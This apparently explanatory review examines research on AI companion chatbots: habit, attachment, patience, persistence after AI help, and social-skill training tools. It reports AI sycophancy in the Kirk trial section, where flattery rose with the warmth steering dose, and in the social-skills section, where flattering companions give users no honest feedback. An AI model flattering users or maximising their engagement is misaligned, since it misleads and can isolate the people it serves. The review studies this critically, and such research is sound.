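The claim that an app trains its users draws on the rat experiments, in which reward and repetition turn a choice into an automatic response. Nobody has reliably reproduced that change in people with the standard test. A company can still bring users back by sending notifications or offering something they want, but users can respond to either without having a habit.

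Where habit plays a part, it probably explains why people start a session better than why they continue it. In laboratory experiments, people override a habitual response within a fraction of a second, which is about as long as it takes to open an app. During an hour-long conversation with a chatbot, they have to decide what to say dozens of times. Someone may therefore open the app without thinking and then stay because they are enjoying the conversation.

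Researchers could test companion users for habit the way they test rats. They would make a companion's replies dull for a week, check that each user had stopped valuing the replies, and count how often people still opened the app at their usual time. The check matters because a user who complains that her companion no longer helps may still open the app because she hopes it will help tonight. Nobody appears to have run this test.

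### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest experiment on how people's feelings about a chatbot change with repeated use. They altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, which is a pattern added to the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They learned the pattern from thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant. Adding it made the model more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

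The researchers set the vector's strength, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Its effect remained steady when simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, whereas users can often talk a model out of following written instructions.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, and 1,996 had at least one session. They talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal topics or government policy, and to use a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier chats. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

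| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
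| Positive mood after a chat | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

In the first session, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people grew bored with the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cold ones. The lift in mood also faded over the sessions.

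By contrast, sadness about the chats ending rose by about 2 points a week overall, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They felt less understood by it as the weeks passed.

Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 commercial models and put the typical 2025 release at about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either extreme. Sycophancy also increased with the dose, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5 in tests on the model, so some of the effects may have come from flattery rather than warmth.

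The 95% confidence intervals rule out warm chatbots improving emotional health by more than 0.05 SD, or social health by more than 0.10 SD, compared with cold ones. Emotional health here mainly combines well-being, anxiety and depression, and social health covers loneliness and connectedness. These results don't show how either kind of chatbot compares with having none. People who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal chats failed to help rather than caused harm, because a separate group who had only one chat ended up about the same as the personal-topic group.

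### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave the next bet while enjoying it less. Over the month, 23% of participants showed this worrying pattern, with their liking falling while their wanting rose.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds because it is lower than chance would produce. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.41 × 0.68) would show both. The lower actual share means that liking and wanting tended to move together. The classification also used only the direction of each change, so a tiny drop counted as much as a large one.

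The comparison between chatbot versions is more informative because people were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the worrying combination. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed personal topics with warm chatbots to people who discussed policy with cold ones, there was one more for every 11 people. However, "wanting" here meant agreeing that one felt sad the week's conversations were over. People also feel sad when a holiday ends, so this is a reasonable measure of attachment but a weak measure of craving.

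As a behavioural measure, participants could leave at once at the end or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to it only once, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. The warm and cold versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly, on average, in how many people said goodbye.

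None of this shows that people formed a habit. The researchers decided when people would chat and paid them to do it, so the results can't show whether a familiar cue would have led them to use the chatbot without being asked.

### Four chats with a plain bot

Bonds with a new chatbot can seem to form very fast. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI. Then 110 of them talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot with no name, face or personality. In the second week, they rated it further below their own companions on most measures. From the third week, the gap began to narrow.

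The questionnaire measured three signs of dependence, adapted from a Facebook addiction scale: how much the companion occupied people's thoughts and time (salience), whether they felt an urge to use it more and more (tolerance), and whether they would be troubled without it (withdrawal). By the fourth week, the plain bot scored only 0.1 points lower than people's own companions on salience, on a seven-point scale, but still 0.64 points lower on withdrawal.

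After four chats, people probably rated the new bot almost as high as the companions they had chosen because they carried over their usual way of answering questions about chatbots. It is unlikely that the bot had come to occupy their lives nearly as much. Hwang and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of the new bot. About a quarter of the participants had also dropped out by then, and those who stayed may have liked the bot more. Four weekly chats are too few to form a habit on any of the timetables above, so high scores on such a scale can't be evidence of one.

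### Signs of addiction on Reddit

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums about chatbots. They used a language model to pick out 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with a companion and classify the companion's role, which was most often friend (36%) or romantic partner (31%). They then used the model to look for six signs based on a well-known account of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, escalating use, distress on stopping, disruption to the rest of life, and failed attempts to quit.

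Companions that acted as romantic partners were associated with mood change (38% of exchanges) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to users' lives was more common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). People may go to a coach because their lives are already in disorder, and then describe that disorder in the same post. This could explain the surprising link between disruption and coaches, which sound more wholesome than AI boyfriends.

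Agarwal and colleagues also set a low bar for signs of addiction, one that most people in a new romantic relationship would meet. They count two signs, preoccupation and mood change, in the case of a user who sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work".

Agarwal and colleagues say the signs are inferences from posts, not diagnoses. In a check of 40 exchanges, the model's labels for the signs matched those of human judges 80% of the time. Posts from the largest forum were included only if other users had voted them up, which probably favours dramatic posts. As in the earlier studies of Reddit posts, the percentages don't measure how common addiction is among users.

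### Habit, attachment or preference?

The evidence for attachment is the strongest. In a large randomised trial, warmer chatbots made people sadder to stop using them, though the average effect was modest. The evidence for preference is also good, because the warmer chatbots were more likeable and made people more interested in AI companionship. The evidence for habit is weak because nobody has studied it properly.

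Continued use doesn't show whether a companion has become a habit. Most of the Character.AI users surveyed again after a year were still using chatbots, but they could have continued out of habit, attachment or enjoyment. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, use of word games such as Wordle lasted longer than use of Replika. The games may have fitted more easily into a routine, since probably few people were emotionally attached to them.

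A deactivation experiment could help to separate habit, attachment and preference. The software that blocks the companion could record each attempt to open it. Attempts made at the usual hour and abandoned without distress would suggest habit. Distress that lasted all day would suggest attachment. People who preferred the companion, without habit or attachment, would find something else to do.

### Must one habit weaken another?

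A habit of using a companion need not weaken habits of seeing people, but the two compete when they share a cue or a time. Opening a companion in bed at midnight doesn't affect a student's habit of going to choir at seven on Thursdays. But if she used to go to the shared kitchen when she felt lonely and now opens the companion instead, each chat replaces a repetition of the kitchen habit. Going by Lally's results, one missed evening probably matters little. Researchers know much less about the effect of missing fifty, because they have studied how habits form far more than how they decay.

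Established habits may even protect friendships. For a man who rings his sister every Sunday after lunch, lunch is the cue to ring, so he doesn't weigh the effort of the call against an easier chat with a companion. A new job with Sunday shifts would break the routine, and he would have to start weighing it. If so, companions would compete most strongly with friends just after people move house, start university or separate from a partner, when the old cues have gone and loneliness is often at its worst.

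A companion habit could also prompt people to contact friends. Singh and colleagues describe attaching a new habit to an existing one as a practical way to establish it. Someone who already opens a companion every evening could message a friend each time they close it, until closing the app became the cue. The companion could suggest this routine, which would be easy to test.

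## Does instant comfort weaken patience and persistence?

A companion replies within seconds at any hour, while a new friendship may take weeks of lunches and slow replies to become rewarding. Critics fear that people who get used to instant comfort will become less patient in general and give up sooner when something is hard. That would be worse than a habit, because changing a routine wouldn't undo it. The fear draws on some of the best-known research in psychology, including the marshmallow test and the theory that willpower runs out, but much of that research has held up badly.

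### How waiting shrinks a reward

Delay discounting is the drop in a reward's value to a person as the wait for it lengthens, just as effort discounting is the drop as the effort rises. Psychologists usually measure it by offering choices between sums of money, such as £20 now or £100 in six months, an example from *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*. They look for the point at which someone finds the two offers equally attractive and calculate a discount rate from it. A common formula is

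$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where A is the size of the reward, D is the wait, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k is the discount rate. Someone who can't decide between £20 now and £100 in six months has a k of about 0.02 per day. A more impatient person has a higher k.

Suppose a woman has a k of 0.2 per day. This evening she can chat with her companion, which gives her comfort worth 4 immediately, or have a slightly awkward coffee with a new colleague, which will lead to friendship worth 10 in ten days. The table shows what each option is worth to her this evening and what it was worth ten days ago.

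| When she chooses | Comfort | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| This evening | 4 / (1 + 0.2 × 0) = 4.0 | 10 / (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 3.3 |
| Ten days ago | 4 / (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.3 | 10 / (1 + 0.2 × 20) = 2.0 |

Ten days ago she would have chosen the coffee, but this evening she opens the app. Her preference flips about 40 hours before the evening, even though the rewards and her k stay the same, because in this formula the first days of waiting reduce a reward's value the most. A ten-day wait takes two thirds off the value of the friendship, and extending the wait from ten days to 20 takes off 40% of what remains.

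She can avoid this by arranging the coffee well in advance, while she still prefers it, and promising to go. If she never plans ahead, she decides each evening, when comfort is immediately available, and chooses comfort every time.

The example works only if the woman is very impatient. If she treated money the same way, she would take £3 today over £100 in six months. If k were below 0.15, she would go for the coffee even on the evening itself. The example also assumes that the coffee gives her no immediate benefit, whereas the Chicago commuters who talked to strangers enjoyed their journeys.

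It also shows that a companion can draw an impatient person away from people without making her any more impatient. To show that instant comfort weakens patience, critics would need evidence that using a companion raises the discount rate, k. Discount rates can change. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* reports three replications in which imagining the future affected discount rates, though thinking about death or poverty did not. But nobody appears to have measured people's discount rates before and after months of using a companion.

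### The marshmallow test

Between 1967 and 1973, the psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues tested several hundred children, most of them about four years old, at a nursery school on the Stanford University campus. Each child could have a small treat straight away, or a better one if they waited, usually for up to 15 minutes, until the researcher came back. In some versions the researchers hid the treat or suggested ways of coping with the wait.

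The marshmallow test became famous because a 1990 follow-up found that children who had waited longer were doing better as teenagers. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, point out that this result rests on few children. The 1990 team reached 185 of the original 653, and found the link only among those who had waited with the treat in view and no advice. In that group of 35 to 48 children, waiting time had a correlation of 0.57 with maths scores and 0.42 with verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and 0.39 with parents' ratings of how well their child could concentrate. With only 35 children, a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.75.

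Watts and colleagues had data on 918 children from ten places across the United States who had taken a seven-minute version of the test at age four and a half. They focused on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree, because most of the other children had waited the full seven minutes, which left little variation to study.

Among the 552 children, waiting time had a correlation of 0.24 with achievement in maths and reading at age 15, about half the size of the original correlations. But the children who waited also tended to come from richer families, with more books and toys at home and mothers who scored higher on a vocabulary test, and any of these could help a child both wait and do well at school. After the researchers adjusted for family background, home life and early development, the link fell to 0.08. When they also adjusted for the child's abilities and behaviour at the time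 of the test, it fell to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant. They found no significant link between waiting time and behaviour problems at 15, even without adjustments.

The remaining link with achievement had little to do with long waits. About a quarter of the children gave in within 20 seconds. After adjustment for background, those who lasted between 20 seconds and two minutes were doing about as well at age 15 as those who waited the full seven minutes. The link therefore seems to reflect whether children gave in almost immediately, more than any benefit of patience.

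### The replies

Other researchers thought Watts and colleagues had drawn too strong a conclusion. The economist Fabian Kosse reanalysed the data with two colleagues. One reason he gives for disagreeing, in LMU Munich's statement *Is the marshmallow test still valid?*, is that waiting seven minutes is much easier than waiting 15. His team estimates that this difference explains about a third of the gap between the old results and the new ones.

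Kosse also objects that some of the adjustments removed part of what the study was trying to measure. If patience helps a four-year-old learn her letters, and knowing her letters helps her at school, then comparing children who know the same number of letters hides some of the benefit of patience. Statisticians call this the bad control problem. When Kosse's team adjusted only for clear alternative explanations, they found a relatively strong link between waiting and later achievement.

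This is a good objection to the last round of adjustments, which included letter recognition at the time of the test. It is weaker against the earlier round, which had already cut the link by two thirds. That round included birth weight and mother's education, which a child's patience can't have affected, though it also included developmental tests at ages two and three, and patience may have affected those scores.

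*Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, another reanalysis, did find that children who waited longer had fewer behaviour problems later. But social support explained the link better than self-control did, so a long wait may mainly be a sign that a child has had dependable adults around. Two teams also used the same data and disagreed about whether the link with behaviour existed at all, which suggests that any effect is not large, since large effects don't usually depend on who analyses the data.

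Jessica Sperber, who led a follow-up of the same American children at age 26, concludes in PsyPost's *An iconic psychology test just took a massive hit to its credibility* that the test "does not reliably predict adult functioning." Children who had waited longer went on to get slightly more education (a correlation of 0.17), but the link nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for family background. They also tended to have a lower body mass index, but they did not differ in drug use or symptoms of depression.

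*Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* (Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues, 2019), which Mischel co-authored, found a similar result in 113 of the original Stanford children, surveyed at an average age of 46. Their waiting time in nursery school had an average correlation of 0.02 with 11 outcomes, including wealth, income, education and saving. The researchers had predicted this before looking at the data. The group was small and mostly prosperous, so the study can't rule out a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that how long a four-year-old waits predicts her finances later in life.

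### Waiting for someone reliable

Waiting for a second marshmallow makes sense only if it will come. In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested whether children take this into account. Before the marshmallow test, 28 children did an art project with a researcher, who offered them some old crayons and said they could wait for better supplies. She brought the better supplies to half the children, but returned to the others empty-handed, apologized and told them to use the old crayons. She then repeated this with stickers.

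Children who had received what the experimenter promised waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds for the second marshmallow, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds for those she had let down. Nine of the 14 children in the first group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 in the second. Because the researchers assigned the children to groups at random, upbringing or innate willpower can't explain the gap, though its exact size is uncertain with so few children.

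Later experiments also suggest that children wait longer when they have reason to trust the other person. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited about 12 minutes on average in the ordinary version of the test, but nine minutes or less after an adult had broken commitments. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* found that five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure.

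We can include trust in the delay formula by multiplying the reward by the chance of getting it. Suppose the woman choosing between her AI companion and a coffee has been dropped by several friends, and thinks this friendship has only an even chance of developing. The friendship is then worth 1.7 to her this evening. Ten days ago it was worth 1.0, and the companion's comfort was worth 1.3. With these values she prefers the companion on both dates, so arranging the coffee ten days ahead would no longer help.

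Her discount rate, k, is the same as before, even though an observer might call her impatient. She needs a colleague who turns up. Someone who relies on an AI companion after a run of cancelled plans may be much like the children who ate the marshmallow after the promised stickers never came, and telling them to show more self-control would not address the problem.

### Does willpower run out?

In the 1990s, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control uses up a limited resource, a theory known as ego depletion. If so, a man who has spent all day being polite to rude customers would have little left for ringing a difficult friend, and he would choose easy comfort most evenings. Popular accounts often compare willpower to a muscle, which suggests that too much easy comfort would weaken it.

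The usual experiment gives people two tasks in a row. One group starts with a task that needs self-control and the other with an easier version, and researchers test whether the first group does worse on the second task. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, write that their earlier review of published experiments found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Another team then corrected for the tendency of small studies to be published only when they find an effect, and the average fell to nearly zero.

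Large joint experiments have mostly supported the correction. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. Participants did either an easy or a hard task with the letter "e", then a test of resisting distraction. Drummond and Philipp (2017), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, describe the effect as trivial and not significantly different from zero.

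Defenders of ego-depletion theory objected to the choice of tasks. In response, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, had 36 laboratories test 3,531 people using one of two procedures. They found a nonsignificant effect of 0.06 SD, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the modest one they had specified. When they included the participants they had originally excluded, the effect was 0.08 SD and barely detectable. The effect seemed larger among people who said they felt tired.

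The evidence that still supports ego depletion theory may only reflect tiredness. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual short task with 30 to 40 minutes of a demanding eye-control test. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, performance on the next task dropped by 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, had already called its replicability well established, partly because of longer and stronger tasks like this one. But the psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that more than half an hour of intense concentration simply makes people tired, as anyone would expect, and that medical workers clean their hands less often at the end of a 12-hour shift for the same reason.

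A nurse who gets home from a tiring shift may well open an AI companion instead of calling her sister. Tiredness could therefore help explain when people use companions. But hers came from the shift rather than the companion, and it will have passed by her day off.

### What a weak measure can support

The marshmallow studies found that people who are bad at waiting do worse in life, but the link is too small to support much. People who say that instant comfort damages character often rely on this link, because they reason that AI companions make people worse at waiting and therefore worse off in life.

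Suppose, generously to the critics, that growing up with a companion shortened a child's wait by 0.3 SD. No study has shown this. Suppose also that the adjusted link of 0.08 found by Watts and colleagues is entirely cause and effect. Achievement at 15 would then fall by

$$0.3 \times 0.08 = 0.024 \text{ SD}$$

which nobody would notice. Even the unadjusted figure of 0.24 gives a fall of only 0.07 SD. And most companion users in the research are adults, while these figures come from four-year-olds alone with a snack.

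Patience may still matter, because a single wait of a few minutes is a poor measure of it. Broader measures do better. Benjamin and colleagues combined the nursery-school marshmallow test with questionnaires about self-control that parents or participants had filled in at around 17, 27 and 37. The combined score had an average correlation of 0.19 with the same 11 mid-life outcomes, and it predicted them equally well without the marshmallow test. A long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand, has also linked ratings of self-control in childhood to adult income and financial planning.

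A correlation of 0.19 is modest but worth taking seriously. The questionnaires also covered attention, coping, concern for others and general ability, so the result reflects more than patience. Research on whether companions erode self-control should measure it this broadly, over years. Companion trials so far have mostly measured loneliness, mood and social contact over a few weeks.

### When the help disappears

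The evidence on persistence is better, because researchers have tested how AI help affects it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the researchers removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

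Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows results for the final problems, which people did without AI.

| Experiment | Solved, AI removed | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
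| Fractions again (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the damage because its exclusions left fewer people who were weak at math in the group without AI. The researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI who were weak at fractions could pass that test by copying from GPT-5. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it.

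The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before any AI appeared and using those to decide whom to exclude. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions to the easy problems, which disappeared when the AI did. The drop in the solve rate shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.02). The overall rise in skipping was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). So in the larger and fairer of the two fraction experiments, AI help made people somewhat worse at fractions but didn't clearly make them give up more.

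The third experiment used reading questions from SAT practice materials, five with AI and then three without. Here both effects were significant. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. People who had used AI skipped about one question in 12, and the others skipped hardly any.

### Answers and hints

Liu and colleagues think the second experiment's average hides a difference between participants who used the AI for answers and those who used it for hints. They asked participants afterwards how they had used it.

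| Use of the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

A hint can work as a scaffold because the person still has to finish the problem. Someone who asks for the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 learns that it is 1/2. Someone who asks for a hint might learn to turn 1/3 into 2/6, then has to do the subtraction, and can use the method again on the next problem. The people who asked for hints did about as well alone as people who had never had AI.

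But participants chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that asking for answers caused the harm. Someone who wanted to collect $3.40 and leave would ask for answers while they were available and skip problems when they weren't. The four groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which is somewhat reassuring, but those problems are a rough test of ability and an even rougher test of motivation.

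The 37 people who ignored the AI did every problem by themselves, like the comparison group, yet they solved 89% of the final problems against the comparison group's 77%. The AI can't have caused that gap, because neither group used it. The 37 were probably keener or better at fractions, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. Randomly assigning some people an AI that gives answers and others an AI that gives only hints would settle whether the type of help matters. Liu and colleagues cite a similar trial in high-school maths, in which a tutor designed to support students' own work reduced the harm from AI help but didn't remove it.

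Nobody knows how long the effects last. The experiment took about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after the AI was removed. Irritation at losing a useful tool may have caused some of the skipping.

### Are friends like fractions?

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up sooner after AI help. One is that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels slower and harder than it used to. The other is that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they could have solved it.

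Both could apply to friendship. Someone used to a reply in two seconds may find a friend's six-hour silence harder to bear. A man who lets a chatbot write every apology to his brother may never learn that he could write one himself, but asking the chatbot what his brother might be upset about would be more like asking for a hint.

In the experiments, the AI did the task that people later had to do alone, but most use of companions isn't like this. If a companion comforts a woman after an argument with her sister, she still has to make up with her sister herself, though she may feel less need to.

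Participants also had no reason to care about the last three fraction problems and faced no penalty for skipping them. People usually care about their friends, and a friend who hears nothing for two weeks may call to ask what is wrong. But there is no set method for resolving a quarrel, and it can take months to find out whether trying again was worth it, so someone who has lost patience has more chances to give up.

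The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the closest test with real relationships. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used the neutral one, but the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

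## Do social skills practised with AI carry over to people?

Social skills practised with a chatbot have to transfer to people, who may respond differently. A woman who rehearses comforting a bereaved friend may find that the friend cries, changes the subject or doesn't want comforting. Practising fractions with a chatbot doesn't raise this problem, because the fractions are the same without it.

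### What useful practice requires

To act as a scaffold for social skills, a companion would have to set challenging but manageable tasks, give honest feedback, and reduce its help as users improve. Evidence would also have to show that users then did better with people.

Ordinary companion apps do badly on the first three counts, mainly because nobody designed them to teach. The user chooses what to talk about, so someone who is bad at comforting people can go for months without comforting anyone. Sycophancy gets in the way of honest feedback, and a company that charges by the month loses money when users stop needing its app. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues that a flattering chatbot you can switch off at will "does not prepare you for friendship with people."

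Purpose-built training tools can do better. Noora, a Stanford chatbot, teaches autistic people to reply with empathy, and Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested it in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. CARE lets novice counsellors practise on simulated patients, and Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*

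| | Ordinary companion | Noora | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whatever the user wants to discuss | Replying with empathy to set remarks | Helping patients who resist advice |
| Feedback | Usually agreement | A grade and an explanation for each reply | Strengths, weaknesses and better wording |
| Withdrawal of help | Usually none | Practice ended after about four weeks | No feedback in the final chat |
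| Test of transfer | Mostly users' own accounts | Video calls with a person | None, since the final chat was also simulated |

Technology is not the main difference. Noora used GPT-4 for grading and CARE used GPT-4o to simulate patients, so a companion company could offer much of this if it wanted to. But both trials stopped the help without fading it gradually.

### Noora and the headache

Each Noora exercise begins with a remark, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user decides whether the remark is positive, negative or neutral, then types or speaks a reply. Noora shows confetti if the reply is good. If the reply is poor, such as "Well mine isn't," Noora explains what is wrong with it and suggests a better one.

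Koegel and colleagues designed Noora so that users can't choose the topic, partly because earlier research had suggested that autistic adults might trust an open-ended chatbot too much and become more isolated.

The trial had 30 autistic participants aged 11 to 35, all of whom had struggled to reply with empathy in a test conversation. Half were supposed to do ten exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while the other half waited. To test whether the skill carried over to people, a specialist in autism chatted with each participant by video for about 20 minutes, before and after the four weeks. The specialist included at least five openings for empathy, such as mentioning waking up with a bad headache or enjoying a weekend at the beach. In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the specialist didn't know which group the participant was in.

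The Noora group replied with empathy to 17% of the openings before the training and 51% after it. The waiting group went from 29% to 31%. The difference between the two gains was

$$(50.9 - 16.7) - (31.4 - 28.9) \approx 32 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is a large gain, and participants made it without Noora's help during the call. (The paper gives the Noora group's average gain as 38 points rather than 34, which doesn't match its own averages.)

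However, the trial is weaker than the term "randomised" suggests. A software fault gave the first ten people assigned to Noora some exercises that didn't call for empathy. The researchers replaced those ten with new recruits matched to people in the waiting group, so two thirds of the Noora group seem not to have been randomly assigned.

The Noora group also started 12 points lower. If that was bad luck on the first test, the group would have caught up without Noora, and only the 20-point gap between the final scores could be credited to Noora. With 15 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap, calculated from the published averages and SDs, runs from about −4 to 44 points.

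Participants seem to have improved less in Noora than they did with a person. Of the 14 with enough data, ten did better in their last 50 exercises than in their first 50, by an average of 13 points. Noora's scoring may have been stricter. It marked down "Sorry to hear that. Me too" for turning attention to the speaker, although human raters thought the reply was fine, while "Bummer" was good enough in the video call.

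The video call was also very similar to the training, since both tested single replies to somebody's good or bad news. Supporting a friend whose mother is dying takes more than one suitable reply. The trial didn't measure whether participants got on better with friends or whether the gain lasted, so Axios goes too far in reporting that the skills transferred to real-world interactions.

Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, describes a second study, in which three autistic interns at a hospital used Noora before or after their shifts. In brief conversations, job coaches mentioned things like a mistake at work and recorded how the interns replied. The interns started Noora at different times, which makes it less likely that something else at the hospital caused the improvement. One intern went from about 50%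 empathic replies to between 75% and 100%. Another, who had been giving brief, literal answers, eventually reached 90% after the researchers let him dictate his practice replies instead of typing them. Three people are too few to show how often this would work, but chatting with a job coach during a shift is a better test of whether the skill carries over to ordinary life than a video call.

### Ninety-four novice counsellors

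Noora's users always got both practice and feedback, so its results can't show whether practice alone would help. Louie and colleagues compared practice with and without feedback in a 75-minute online session with 94 people who had studied subjects such as psychology or social work but had less than a year's counselling experience.

Everyone began with a ten-minute text chat with a simulated patient, a man who felt alone after a holiday. They then practised for 20 minutes with a second patient, a veteran trying to reconnect with his children. A randomly chosen half could see feedback on each of their messages, including a suggested rewording. Finally, everyone chatted for ten minutes with a third patient, a young adult with low self-esteem. Software trained on experts' judgements scored every message. The table shows the change in the share of each kind of message from the first chat to the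 last, in percentage points.

| Kind of message | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 (not significant) | 15.0 |
| Good reflection of what the patient said | +1.4 (not significant) | +3.7 | 2.3 (not significant) |
| Good question | +2.4 (not significant) | +6.6 | 4.1 (not significant) |
| Poor suggestion | −5.9 | −5.5 (not significant) | 0.4 (not significant) |

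Only the result for empathy shows that feedback made a difference. The feedback group improved significantly at reflections and questions, while the practice-only group didn't, but the gap between the groups wasn't significant for either skill. Practice alone helped in one way, by reducing the number of poor suggestions people made.

Whether practice alone made people less empathic is less clear. The third patient was less open about their feelings than the first, which invited more questions and less sympathy. No group went without practice, so the 9.6-point fall could be due to practising, the change of patient, or both. The 15-point difference doesn't have this problem, because both groups met the same patients in the same order.

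Louie and colleagues think the counsellors learned from how the simulated patients reacted. The researchers had instructed the patients to resist suggestions, so the counsellors made fewer poor suggestions. But the patients responded much the same way whether or not a message was empathic, so counsellors who got no feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathic.

If that is right, an ordinary companion could be a poor teacher even when it is pleasant. Suppose a companion mentions having a hard day, and the man using it responds by talking about his lunch. It asks what he ate, as warmly as it would have replied if he had asked about its day. He learns nothing from either reply, whereas a friend might go quiet, which would give him a chance to notice that he had ignored the remark.

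In *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) describe SimPatient, a simulated patient that trains people to counsel heavy drinkers. After each message, it updates its estimates of things like the patient's confidence in resisting a drink, so the counsellor can see the effect of a clumsy remark. Steenstra and colleagues also note that language models tend to be agreeable, which makes it hard to simulate patients who resist or deceive. The professional and student counsellors who tried SimPatient were highly satisfied with it, but people can enjoy a training tool without learning much from it.

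Honest feedback also has drawbacks. CARE corrected one user on six messages out of seven, and the user concluded that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI." A companion that corrected its users this often would probably lose many of them. Some people also felt less secure when the feedback disappeared for the last chat, which is a reason to fade it out gradually.

### More confident, but no better

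The counsellors who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening and questioning, by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale (0.44 SD), although they showed less empathy and didn't improve at reflections or questions. They had ranked slightly higher on skill than on confidence before practising, but ranked higher on confidence afterwards. The group that got feedback showed no significant rise in confidence in these skills, though the difference between the groups was not significant.

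People who report that a companion has made them better with others may only feel more skilled. In the counsellor trial, the least skilled quarter overestimated themselves the most. Any noisy test would produce some of this pattern, because people who score badly partly through bad luck will look overconfident. The trial result is still a reason not to rely on users' own accounts, which make up much of the evidence that companions help with rehearsal.

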